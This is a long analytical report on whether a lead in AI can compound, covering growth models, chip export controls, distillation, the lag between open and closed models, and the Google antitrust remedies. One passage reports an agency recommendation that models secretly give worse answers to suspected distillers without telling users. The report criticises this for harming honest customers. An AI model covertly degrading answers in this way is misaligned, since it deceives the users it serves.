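The follower is never more than a year behind, but its share falls from a third to a hundredth in less than a year. The lead compounds by the earlier test, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two outputs rises from 0.7 to 2.4 and then to 4.6. This happens even though neither country does anything to help or hinder the other.

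### How fast could an economy double?

No economy can reach infinite output, so the argument depends on how much growth speeds up before something stops it. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. In the table, a 99% share requires an economy that doubles every two days. Davidson thinks factories and other physical capital might eventually double in weeks, but estimates that soon after AI could do all human work, they would take about a year to double. If growth settled at that pace, a one-year lag would give the leader 67% of the two countries' combined output, and a six-month lag would give it 59%.

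A longer lag can produce the same dominance with slower growth. In Davidson's example, one economy starts 50% larger than another, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both later speed up until they double every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. But this assumes the follower takes 14 years to repeat the leader's progress. If it can copy the leader's technology in two years, the leader will be only twice as large.

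Outgrowing the rest of the world is even harder for a single company. Davidson imagines one that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before others match its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns, it would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled once a year, it would need almost nine years.

Growth would also stop eventually, when technology or resources reached their limits, and followers could then catch up. The leader might prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar power in space could keep its lead permanently. But a country with 60% of world output might not be able to claim more than 60% of these resources, especially if other countries understood how much the resources mattered.

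### Trade and the need for allies

Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest trade with each other, they form a larger economy, which by the same logic would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest.

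Davidson thinks AI could bring the United States above half of world output by itself, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would go from 25% to about 73%. But Britain went from 1% to 8% over four centuries, which is weak evidence that a country can go from 25% to 73%.

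A bloc would be closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of world output, but losing any one of them would bring the bloc below half. Members might also hesitate because a majority of the bloc could later outgrow the rest in the same way. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together.

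No country can currently make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover its earlier output in about 19 months. However, the losses might not be equal. Nobody else can yet replace the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing circuits onto chips. A supplier like this could demand a large part of the gains in return for continuing to sell.

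### Would knowledge still spread?

Davidson thinks the most serious objection is that rivals can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology that others had developed. Even an announcement can help rivals. OpenAI made models similar to o1 easier to build when it published a graph showing that o1 improved with more computing time.

Trade would spread much more of the leader's technology to other countries. The leader's AI would be most valuable when combined with workers and factories, and most of those are abroad. American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots could then build more robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to ban its own companies from very profitable sales. Davidson therefore thinks a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated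 effort to keep its technology to itself. A small group that had seized the state could order this and have obedient AI carry it out. An American-led bloc might also attempt it against authoritarian countries.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replies that such an effort may be unnecessary, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If a rival needs a year to copy a new machine, and the leader makes 100 years of ordinary progress in that time, the copy will be 100 years out of date. There would also be fewer leaks, because few or no humans would know the most important secrets.

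This reply is convincing only if the rival has much worse AI. If the rival's AI also speeds up copying 100-fold, it can copy the machine in four days, and the copy will be only a year out of date at the old pace of progress. With a tenfold speedup, copying takes five weeks and the copy is ten years out of date. Rivals might rent comparable AI from the leader's companies, as long as those companies compete for foreign customers. Davidson accepts that spying would decline but thinks published results and products on sale spread more knowledge than spies. A leader that kept its best AI at home could therefore pull away much faster than one that sold it.

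### Would other countries let it happen?

Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, but they could matter more than any of the economic objections. A large economy does not give a country control over a rival with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either. A leader far ahead in technology might eventually gain the ability to destroy a rival's missiles before launch. A rival that expected this would have a strong reason to act first, by threatening war, withholding raw materials or joining a competing bloc.

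It would have to act early. In the table, the leader takes about 11 months to go from 67% to 92%, and then only 33 days to reach 99%. A new alliance or treaty could take years to negotiate, so governments that waited until the leader was ten times as large would probably be too late. If growth settled at one doubling a year, they would have much more time, and the leader might never get that far ahead.

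### Slowing rivals with export controls

A state can also protect its lead by slowing its rivals. The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the memory and machinery needed to make them. A Chinese developer that learns a new training method still needs chips to use it, so export controls can preserve a lead even when knowledge spreads. They therefore raise the carry-over. Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the world is for the United States and its allies to extend these controls.

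Some Chinese companies had avoided the restrictions by renting chips in other countries' data centres. The US Commerce Department moved to stop this on 16 November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The new rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on.

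Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that rented chips abroad could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

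China has far less AI compute than the United States, and Chinese manufacturers can't yet close the gap. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Export controls are a large part of the reason, because they keep Huawei's manufacturer from buying the most advanced lithography machines and limit Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

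Even so, China's own production is improving. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these figures imply that the gap in total compute would halve, from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but its lead over chips made entirely in China would not be compounding.

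Many chips have also reached China despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. These figures exclude chips rented abroad. The controls were therefore easy to evade on a large scale, but the amount of smuggling also suggests that buyers could not get enough chips legally.

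Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) also object that the controls encourage China to build its own industry. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The newsletter Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41% in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper specifications, but attributed this to a pause in Nvidia's exports. Huawei's share of the Chinese market can rise simply because Nvidia sells less there, even if China as a whole falls further behind.

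The effects of American and Chinese policy are also hard to separate. In January 2026, the United States reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, as IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes. According to Eye on China, Nvidia had sold none by late April, and the US commerce secretary said this was because Beijing had not let companies buy them. The Chinese government seems to have accepted a shortage to give its own chip makers more customers. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

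*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the proposed sales of H200 chips, at their maximum of 890,000, would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply a smaller effect. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing speed, so 890,000 of them would roughly double what Huawei will produce in 2026. Even the smaller effect is a very large increase from one decision, and either government can reverse its part of that decision.

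The effect on models is less clear. Eye on China argues that the controls have not created a significant gap at the frontier, and the best Chinese models are still only months behind. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) describes a CNBC report suggesting that the gap could widen through 2027 if the United States restricts both chips and distillation. But comparing each country's best model leaves out how many copies each can run, and Davidson argues that the total amount of AI labour drives growth.

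The value of the controls therefore depends on when growth speeds up. If growth speeds up before 2030, China will probably have only a small fraction as much compute as America to run its AI during the years that matter most. If it speeds up much later, China may already have a chip industry that the United States can no longer restrict.

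## Can competitors still catch up?

Export controls limit how much compute a Chinese developer can get, but not how efficiently it uses that compute. Most challengers have less compute than the leader and must use it more efficiently to catch up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. A follower with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or distil the leader's models.

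Each route closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new training method lets everyone do three times as much with each chip, a leader with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute can push a developer to invent new methods. A huge training run is very expensive if it fails, so a leader may stick to methods it trusts, while a follower may try riskier ones that could save a lot of compute.

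But testing a method also takes compute, and a leader can run more tests. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so the leader gains more from them even if a follower invents them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that describe how models improve with size, and reasoning models. They may not have needed all that compute to come up with these ideas, but their record gives little reason to expect more ideas from developers with less compute. Still, a follower can get ahead only by inventing methods, because copying and distillation mainly help it reach the leader's level.

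### Copying the leader's methods

A follower can learn a method from a paper, a new employee or the leader's product. Sometimes it learns a lot just from seeing that something is possible. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's system scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute.

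Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several developers, including DeepSeek with R1, released their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

Copying takes fewer resources than inventing, but MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They could avoid most of that experimental compute if they already knew what the leaders had learned. Epoch AI points out that knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. A leader can read a follower's papers, download its open-weight models and hire its staff, then apply what it learns with ten times the chips.

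### Distilling the leader's models

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because a leader usually has less to learn from a weaker model. In the original technique, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next word. Outsiders usually can't see all those probabilities, so they collect the larger model's answers and train on them. scaling01 points out that a follower can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers.

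Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through at least 10 million exchanges, which might have produced 100 billion tokens.

The benefit depends on the size of the smaller model and on the test. These are Epoch AI's figures for R1 and three models that DeepSeek distilled from it:

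| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill on the MATH problems but did little better than random guessing on the four-choice science questions. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a general model.

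There is little evidence on how much distillation helps general models. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the reason. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. From examples like these, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. For its model to reason well in many settings, the follower also has to do its own large-scale training by trial and error.

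A rough calculation converts a compute lead into time. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, the leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year. A follower with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would be almost 13 months behind. If distillation made the follower's compute go four times as far, the gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, or five months. The inputs are only assumptions, but five months is close to the lags researchers have measured. On the same assumptions, a leader that completely stopped distillation could more than double the lag without improving its own model.

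Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, though another breakthrough as large as reasoning models might change that. It guesses that the gap between American and Chinese developers has been fairly stable, which would explain why Chinese models haven't fallen far behind. The gap could soon widen, because American developers are about to get data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars.

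### The lag so far

Public measures don't show open-weight models falling steadily further behind closed ones, as they would if the closed developers' lead, measured in time, were compounding. The average lag on Epoch AI's index was three months up to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, a difference small enough to be measurement error.

Raschka calculated how far behind individual models were on the day their weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, the figures were 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed since its release. A lag always grows between releases, so an analyst should compare lags on release days or use a long average.

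Gaps in points can change even faster. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that in October the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). An observer could have concluded in October that open-weight models had nearly caught up, and in December that the leaders were out of reach.

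The lag in cybersecurity is longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months. By mid-2026 the lag was 4 to 7 months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model at the time, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long simulated attacks.

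Barry's October estimate of six to seven months comes from different tests, so it doesn't mean the lag had grown again. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model was now GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, scored 162 and 165, and the best closed models had reached 171.

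### Why the true lag may be longer

Public comparisons miss the time when only a developer's own staff can use a model, as with Mythos Preview. scaling01 argues that American developers also test for safety more thoroughly, which could hide another month of their lead, and that they may hold back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty.

Benchmarks can also miss everyday work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff might do, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

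Equal scores also don't mean two developers can do equal amounts of work, because one model may need more chips for each answer. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K3 has nearly twice as many parameters as a Claude model it beat on some tests. But followers' models are often cheaper for customers. A long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

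Raschka's method makes the lag look slightly longer than it was. He dates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, but the company had been selling access to the model since 23 October. As a commercial product, it was 52 days behind Anthropic's model.

A leader can profit even when its competitors are only a short way behind. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". Once they can do a task, its price falls sharply, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable. A four-month lag gives the leader four months to charge a high price for each new ability.

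### When the leader changes

Competition among the closed developers is better evidence against a simple compounding lead. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion. In one year, OpenAI's revenue went from about two and a half times Anthropic's to less than three-fifths of it.

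Anthropic's revenue figures include the full value of sales through partners, while OpenAI's usual figures do not. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue had been adjusted to match Anthropic's method. Without the adjustment, it was about $50 billion. The same adjustment would raise OpenAI's quarterly revenue by 40%, to $14 billion, which is still less than Anthropic's.

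OpenAI lost a large lead in revenue despite having more compute. Either little of its revenue lead carried over from one year to the next, or Anthropic had a strong advantage elsewhere. This counts against the idea that whoever is ahead in AI will stay ahead.

Anthropic's lead may be harder to reverse than OpenAI's was if Anthropic's models are now speeding up its research as much as METR believes. OpenAI built its lead before AI did much of the work of AI research.

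A change at the top is also weak evidence that companies further down are catching up. Suppose the two leading companies have revenues of 100 and 90, and the next largest has 50. A year later, their revenues are 200, 240 and 60. The leaders have changed places, but the third company has gone from half the top company's revenue to a quarter.

Positions within the leading group can change quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, nine points more than the Gemini model Google released in early September. That put Google within three points of Anthropic and OpenAI. Part of the gain is because Argon is a flagship model, while the September release was a Flash model, which Google designs for speed and low cost.

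New entrants are a better test of whether the group is closed. xAI joined it and Meta caught up with it, but both had access to enormous funding, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary start-up could do the same.

### How leaders can block followers

A leader can make distillation harder by withholding its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that about five months later, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but Epoch AI's scores also put GLM-5.3 fairly close to Mythos Preview.

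Anthropic's restriction gave defenders time but did not keep the ability exclusive, perhaps partly because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable, in the same month. Withholding a model does little to stop distillation if a competitor sells one that is almost as good.

A leader can also sell its model but try to exclude anyone who wants to copy it. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that the companies hid behind resellers and automatically switched to another route when a developer blocked one. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the agencies advised developers to subtly alter their answers to requests that are very likely to be distillation,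 without telling the user.

Secretly giving worse answers to accounts suspected of distillation can harm honest customers. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is distilling, and that a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. About ten out of every eleven flagged accounts would then be honest. A developer could avoid most of these mistakes by acting only on very strong evidence, but it would also miss more of the distillation. An obedient model would give worse answers to anyone its operator chose, including a competitor using the service legitimately.

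We don't yet know how well such defences work. After American developers strengthened them, Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months, and some people concluded that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October as evidence against this, and notes that Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's gains to its own design. But Moonshot could have used outputs it had collected earlier, or found a way around the defences. The claim that Chinese progress doesn't depend on distillation would be more convincing if the lag stayed near three months for another two or three generations of models.

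Secrecy and retention bonuses can slow copying, and a leader can buy a promising inventor's company or hire its team before it becomes a rival. Reserving chips affects all three routes, because a follower needs compute to test its own ideas, reproduce someone else's, or train on a leader's outputs. If suppliers can deliver 100 units of compute next year and the leader has reserved 80, its rivals have to share the remaining 20 until production expands. The leader might even reserve more chips than it can use well, to keep them from rivals.

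User feedback could also make it harder for followers to catch up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may come to dominate some tasks by training directly on this feedback. A rival could distil the resulting model from its answers, but it would not have the ongoing feedback that keeps improving them.

Leaders have less control over open-weight models that people have already downloaded. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip reach frontier performance within a year. But further progress by this route depends on companies continuing to publish their models. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved away from its earlier commitment to open release.

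### When catching up becomes infeasible

Catching up is infeasible for competitors if all three of these conditions hold:

1. No rival can finance the compute it needs and get it delivered before the leader moves out of reach.
2. The lag keeps growing in months over several generations of models, and forecasts of when a rival will reach the leader's present level keep moving further away.
3. No route of diffusion stays open. Rivals can't distil the leader's models, learn its methods, or build on open-weight models close to the frontier.

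If the first condition fails, a rival can pay to rediscover what it can't copy. If the second fails, followers reach each level of capability after a roughly constant delay, but that delay may give the leader a larger advantage as progress speeds up. If the third fails, a follower can reach the leader's level with less compute than the leader used.

None of the conditions clearly held for the field as a whole in December 2026. Google and Meta could finance frontier compute, leading open-weight models were three to six months behind, and Chinese developers were still producing strong models despite the new defences. A start-up with $1 billion is in a worse position because it can't pay for a frontier data centre. So are Chinese developers, which may have the money but can't buy enough advanced chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the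 next two or three years.

These conditions can also change at different speeds. A leader can withdraw a model from sale in a day, while a rival may need years to build data centres. An analyst should therefore ask how a follower would manage if it lost access to the leader's models tomorrow. In the earlier illustration, the follower's lag would gradually grow from five months to almost 13, unless it could get more compute or find better methods of its own.

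## Can regulators still act in time?

A regulator can sometimes give competitors what they can't get on their own, such as the leader's data or a fair chance to reach its customers. First it has to notice the lead, prove that the leader broke a law (or persuade legislators to pass a new one), order a remedy, and enforce it. The lead may keep growing throughout these steps. The last column of the table shows how long they took in the US government's case against Google over its search engine.

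| Step | What can go wrong | The Google search case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the lead | The evidence is inside the company, or officials watch the wrong market | Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020, the year the government sued |
| Prove a breach or pass a law | The leader has done nothing illegal, or a bill stalls | 45 months from complaint to ruling |
| Order a remedy | The judge fears harming customers, or the market has changed since the trial | Another 13 months |
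| Enforce it | The company appeals, disputes the details or finds a way around the order | Data sharing was still months away in May 2026, 66 months after the complaint |

The second step could be the hardest in AI. American law allows a monopoly that a company earned with a better product, but forbids gaining or keeping one by shutting rivals out. A developer whose models speed up its own research could pull far ahead without breaking that rule, leaving a competition authority with no case to bring. Noticing such a lead is also difficult, since even METR's inspectors could not publish most of their best evidence about Anthropic.

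### What the court found about Google

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020. On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, on terms that excluded rivals. It paid Apple about $20 billion for this in 2022.

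Mehta announced the remedies on 2 September 2025 in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which describes a self-reinforcing loop. Default placement brought Google more searches, and data from those searches improved its results. Better results attracted users and advertisers, and the advertising revenue paid for more default deals.

Users entered nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of Google's main ranking models used 13 months of searches and clicks, as much data as Bing collects in more than 17 years. Of 3.7 million distinct search phrases sampled over a week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

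This seems to conflict with Allcott and colleagues' estimate that Google's data would barely change Bing's market share. Mehta accepted that sharing data might do little for Bing on desktop, where it already has default placement and good results. On mobile, though, Bing had 1.3% of searches and Google had 95%, so the same data could help much more. Small search engines would also gain more than large ones.

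### What the court ordered and refused

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on 5 December, sets the terms for six years. It bans exclusive deals and limits each default deal to one year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of the data behind its web index and ranking models, charging only what the data costs to supply. For five years, competitors can use Google's search results and advertisements while they build something better. They can do so for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year, and the limit then falls so that they don't come to depend on Google.

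Mehta refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. A forced sale requires stronger evidence that illegal conduct caused the monopoly, and Google had also stayed ahead through good engineering. The government's own expert expected a sale to shift only 7% of the market to rivals.

The judge also let Google keep paying for default placement. Under a ban, many distributors might have kept Google as the default anyway, and Google would have kept the same traffic while saving billions. Others would have lost income they relied on, and Mozilla feared that its Firefox browser might not survive. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects in *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* that the remedies leave the conduct at the centre of the case largely untouched.

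### How generative AI changed the remedy

No witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. At the later hearing on remedies, generative AI was a main subject of the first witness's testimony. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with 140 million for Google's own Gemini app.

This led Mehta to extend the remedy to a market the original case had not covered. Google can't make exclusive deals for its AI products, and AI companies that plan to compete in search can apply for its data. But the new competition also made him more cautious. Investors were giving AI companies so much money that some might be able to outbid Google for default placement, which made a ban on payments seem less necessary.

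The extension may already be too narrow. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which explains the final judgment, limits the extension to AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. An agent that mainly writes software would probably fall outside that definition, although such agents are now a large part of the AI business.

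The Reason Foundation, in *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, takes the timing as evidence that antitrust law has limited use in markets that change quickly. New technology did threaten Google sooner than the lawsuit did, but the Justice Department argues that AI products could still fall short of their potential in search if Google uses the same methods against them. In that case, the ban on exclusive AI deals may matter more than anything the court did about search.

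### The appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and filed its main arguments on 22 May, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google says it won its position through "competition on the merits". Google also asked Mehta to suspend parts of the judgment during the appeal. He refused in May because data sharing had not started and nobody could yet point to concrete harm from it, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), but Google can ask again.

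The government has appealed too. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, no longer seeks the sale of Chrome but still seeks to stop Google from paying for default placement. The states also want to end these payments, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

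The dispute is partly about whose losses a judge may consider. Mehta weighed the benefits of more competition against the harm to phone makers, browser developers and their customers. The Justice Department argues that a judge must first ensure the remedy will restore competition, and can consider other people's losses only when choosing between remedies that would work. It relies on a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court made the chemical company du Pont give up its shares in General Motors despite the cost to innocent shareholders.

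The Department of Justice warns that if the government is wrong about this, "the most successful monopolists could often be subject to the weakest remedies". The longer a company dominates, the more other businesses depend on its payments and the better its product becomes relative to its rivals', so removing its advantages hurts more people. In Arthur's model, too, the subsidy needed to reverse a lead rises as the lead grows. An AI company whose models run hospitals and banks could make a similar argument against almost any serious remedy.

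The Justice Department and Google both asked the appeals court to hear the Google search case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They disagree about how to carry out the existing order, and Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused the government of demanding measures that go beyond it.

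### Fifty-eight months against a lead of four

The ruling on remedies came just over 58 months after the government filed its complaint. In that time, an AI developer that stays four months ahead of its rivals can release 14 successive advances and have each to itself for four months.

The case could also end up being against the wrong company. If the government had sued OpenAI in late 2025, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in revenue within a year, long before any ruling.

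Regulators can act in time as long as a remedy would still work, and that period may end long before or long after a lawsuit does. If a firm stays four months ahead for ten years, a remedy in the fifth year can still help. Google's long dominance hurt its competitors, but it also meant that a slow case could still target the dominant company.

### Nineteen days in June

Governments can move much faster when they treat AI as a security matter. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

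Officials can impose export controls quickly because Congress has already given them the power. They don't have to define a market, prove that a company excluded its rivals, or wait for a judge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most of their decisions from the usual rules on public notice and comment and from most court review.

Those exemptions remove much of the protection against mistakes and abuse. The same officials can make the accusation and decide the case. The company may not see all the evidence, and its customers and competitors have no right to a hearing. A government could use this power against a company that criticised it, or to help one it favoured.

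The rules are also hard to discover, so developers can't easily comply with them. An executive order that month asked developers for early access to their models but stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), from the news site The Information, reported that officials would not explain how the system worked.

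Taking a model off the market does not necessarily reduce its developer's lead. The developer loses sales, and so has less money to spend on compute. But if its own researchers can still use the model, they can keep using it to develop better ones, while rivals can no longer rent it or train their own models on its outputs. A long withdrawal could therefore leave the developer further ahead in research.

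A competition authority can take a middle course by issuing an interim order, which makes a company stop doing something while an investigation continues. It can do this if the company has probably broken the law and waiting would cause serious harm. In December 2025, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. The authority acted within months and had to give reasons that Meta could challenge in court. Interim orders work best when they preserve something rivals already have. An order that made a developer hand over its training data would be much harder to justify, because nobody could take the data back if the developer later won.

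### Which remedy weakens which loop

A remedy can succeed on its own terms and still miss the loop that keeps the leader ahead.

| Remedy | Loop it weakens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data sharing | User data | Privacy, and less reason to compete for customers |
| Interoperability (making products work together) | User data, where personal history keeps customers from leaving | The leader controls the technical details |
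| Merger control | Talent, and purchases of future rivals | Deals that hire the staff without buying the company |
| Separation of businesses | Money and compute | Courts rarely order it |
| Public compute | Money and compute | Cost and construction time |
| Audits | AI research and influence over rules | They often come after the event |
| Disclosure of internal models | AI research | It reveals a lead but doesn't reduce it |

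Forced data sharing can hurt the customers it is supposed to help, as Hagiu and Wright warn. If a developer expects to gain $10 from what it learns from each new customer, it may offer a discount of up to $10 to win that customer. If it has to share what it learns with every rival, the data gives it no advantage and the discount disappears. Customers then benefit overall only if sharing improves the products by more than the discount was worth. This objection is stronger when rivals are close, because they were already competing hard for customers. Mehta tried to protect the incentive to invest by requiring Google to share only a single snapshot of its index data and none of its algorithms.

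Sharing also creates new risks, since a company could obtain people's search data by pretending it planned to compete. Google wanted recipients to prove every year that they still qualified, while the government preferred audits. The US District Court for the District of Columbia chose yearly checks because an audit might come only after a company had misused the data.

Interoperability would let a customer take an assistant's memory to a competitor, or use one company's agent with another's software. Google's second antitrust case, about the technology that places advertisements on websites, shows how judges may use this remedy. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to integrate its advertising products closely with rivals' products. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". But Brinkema refused to break up the business. In *The Google Remedies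 Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law, but neither took away the means it used to compete unfairly. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, supported the government in both cases.

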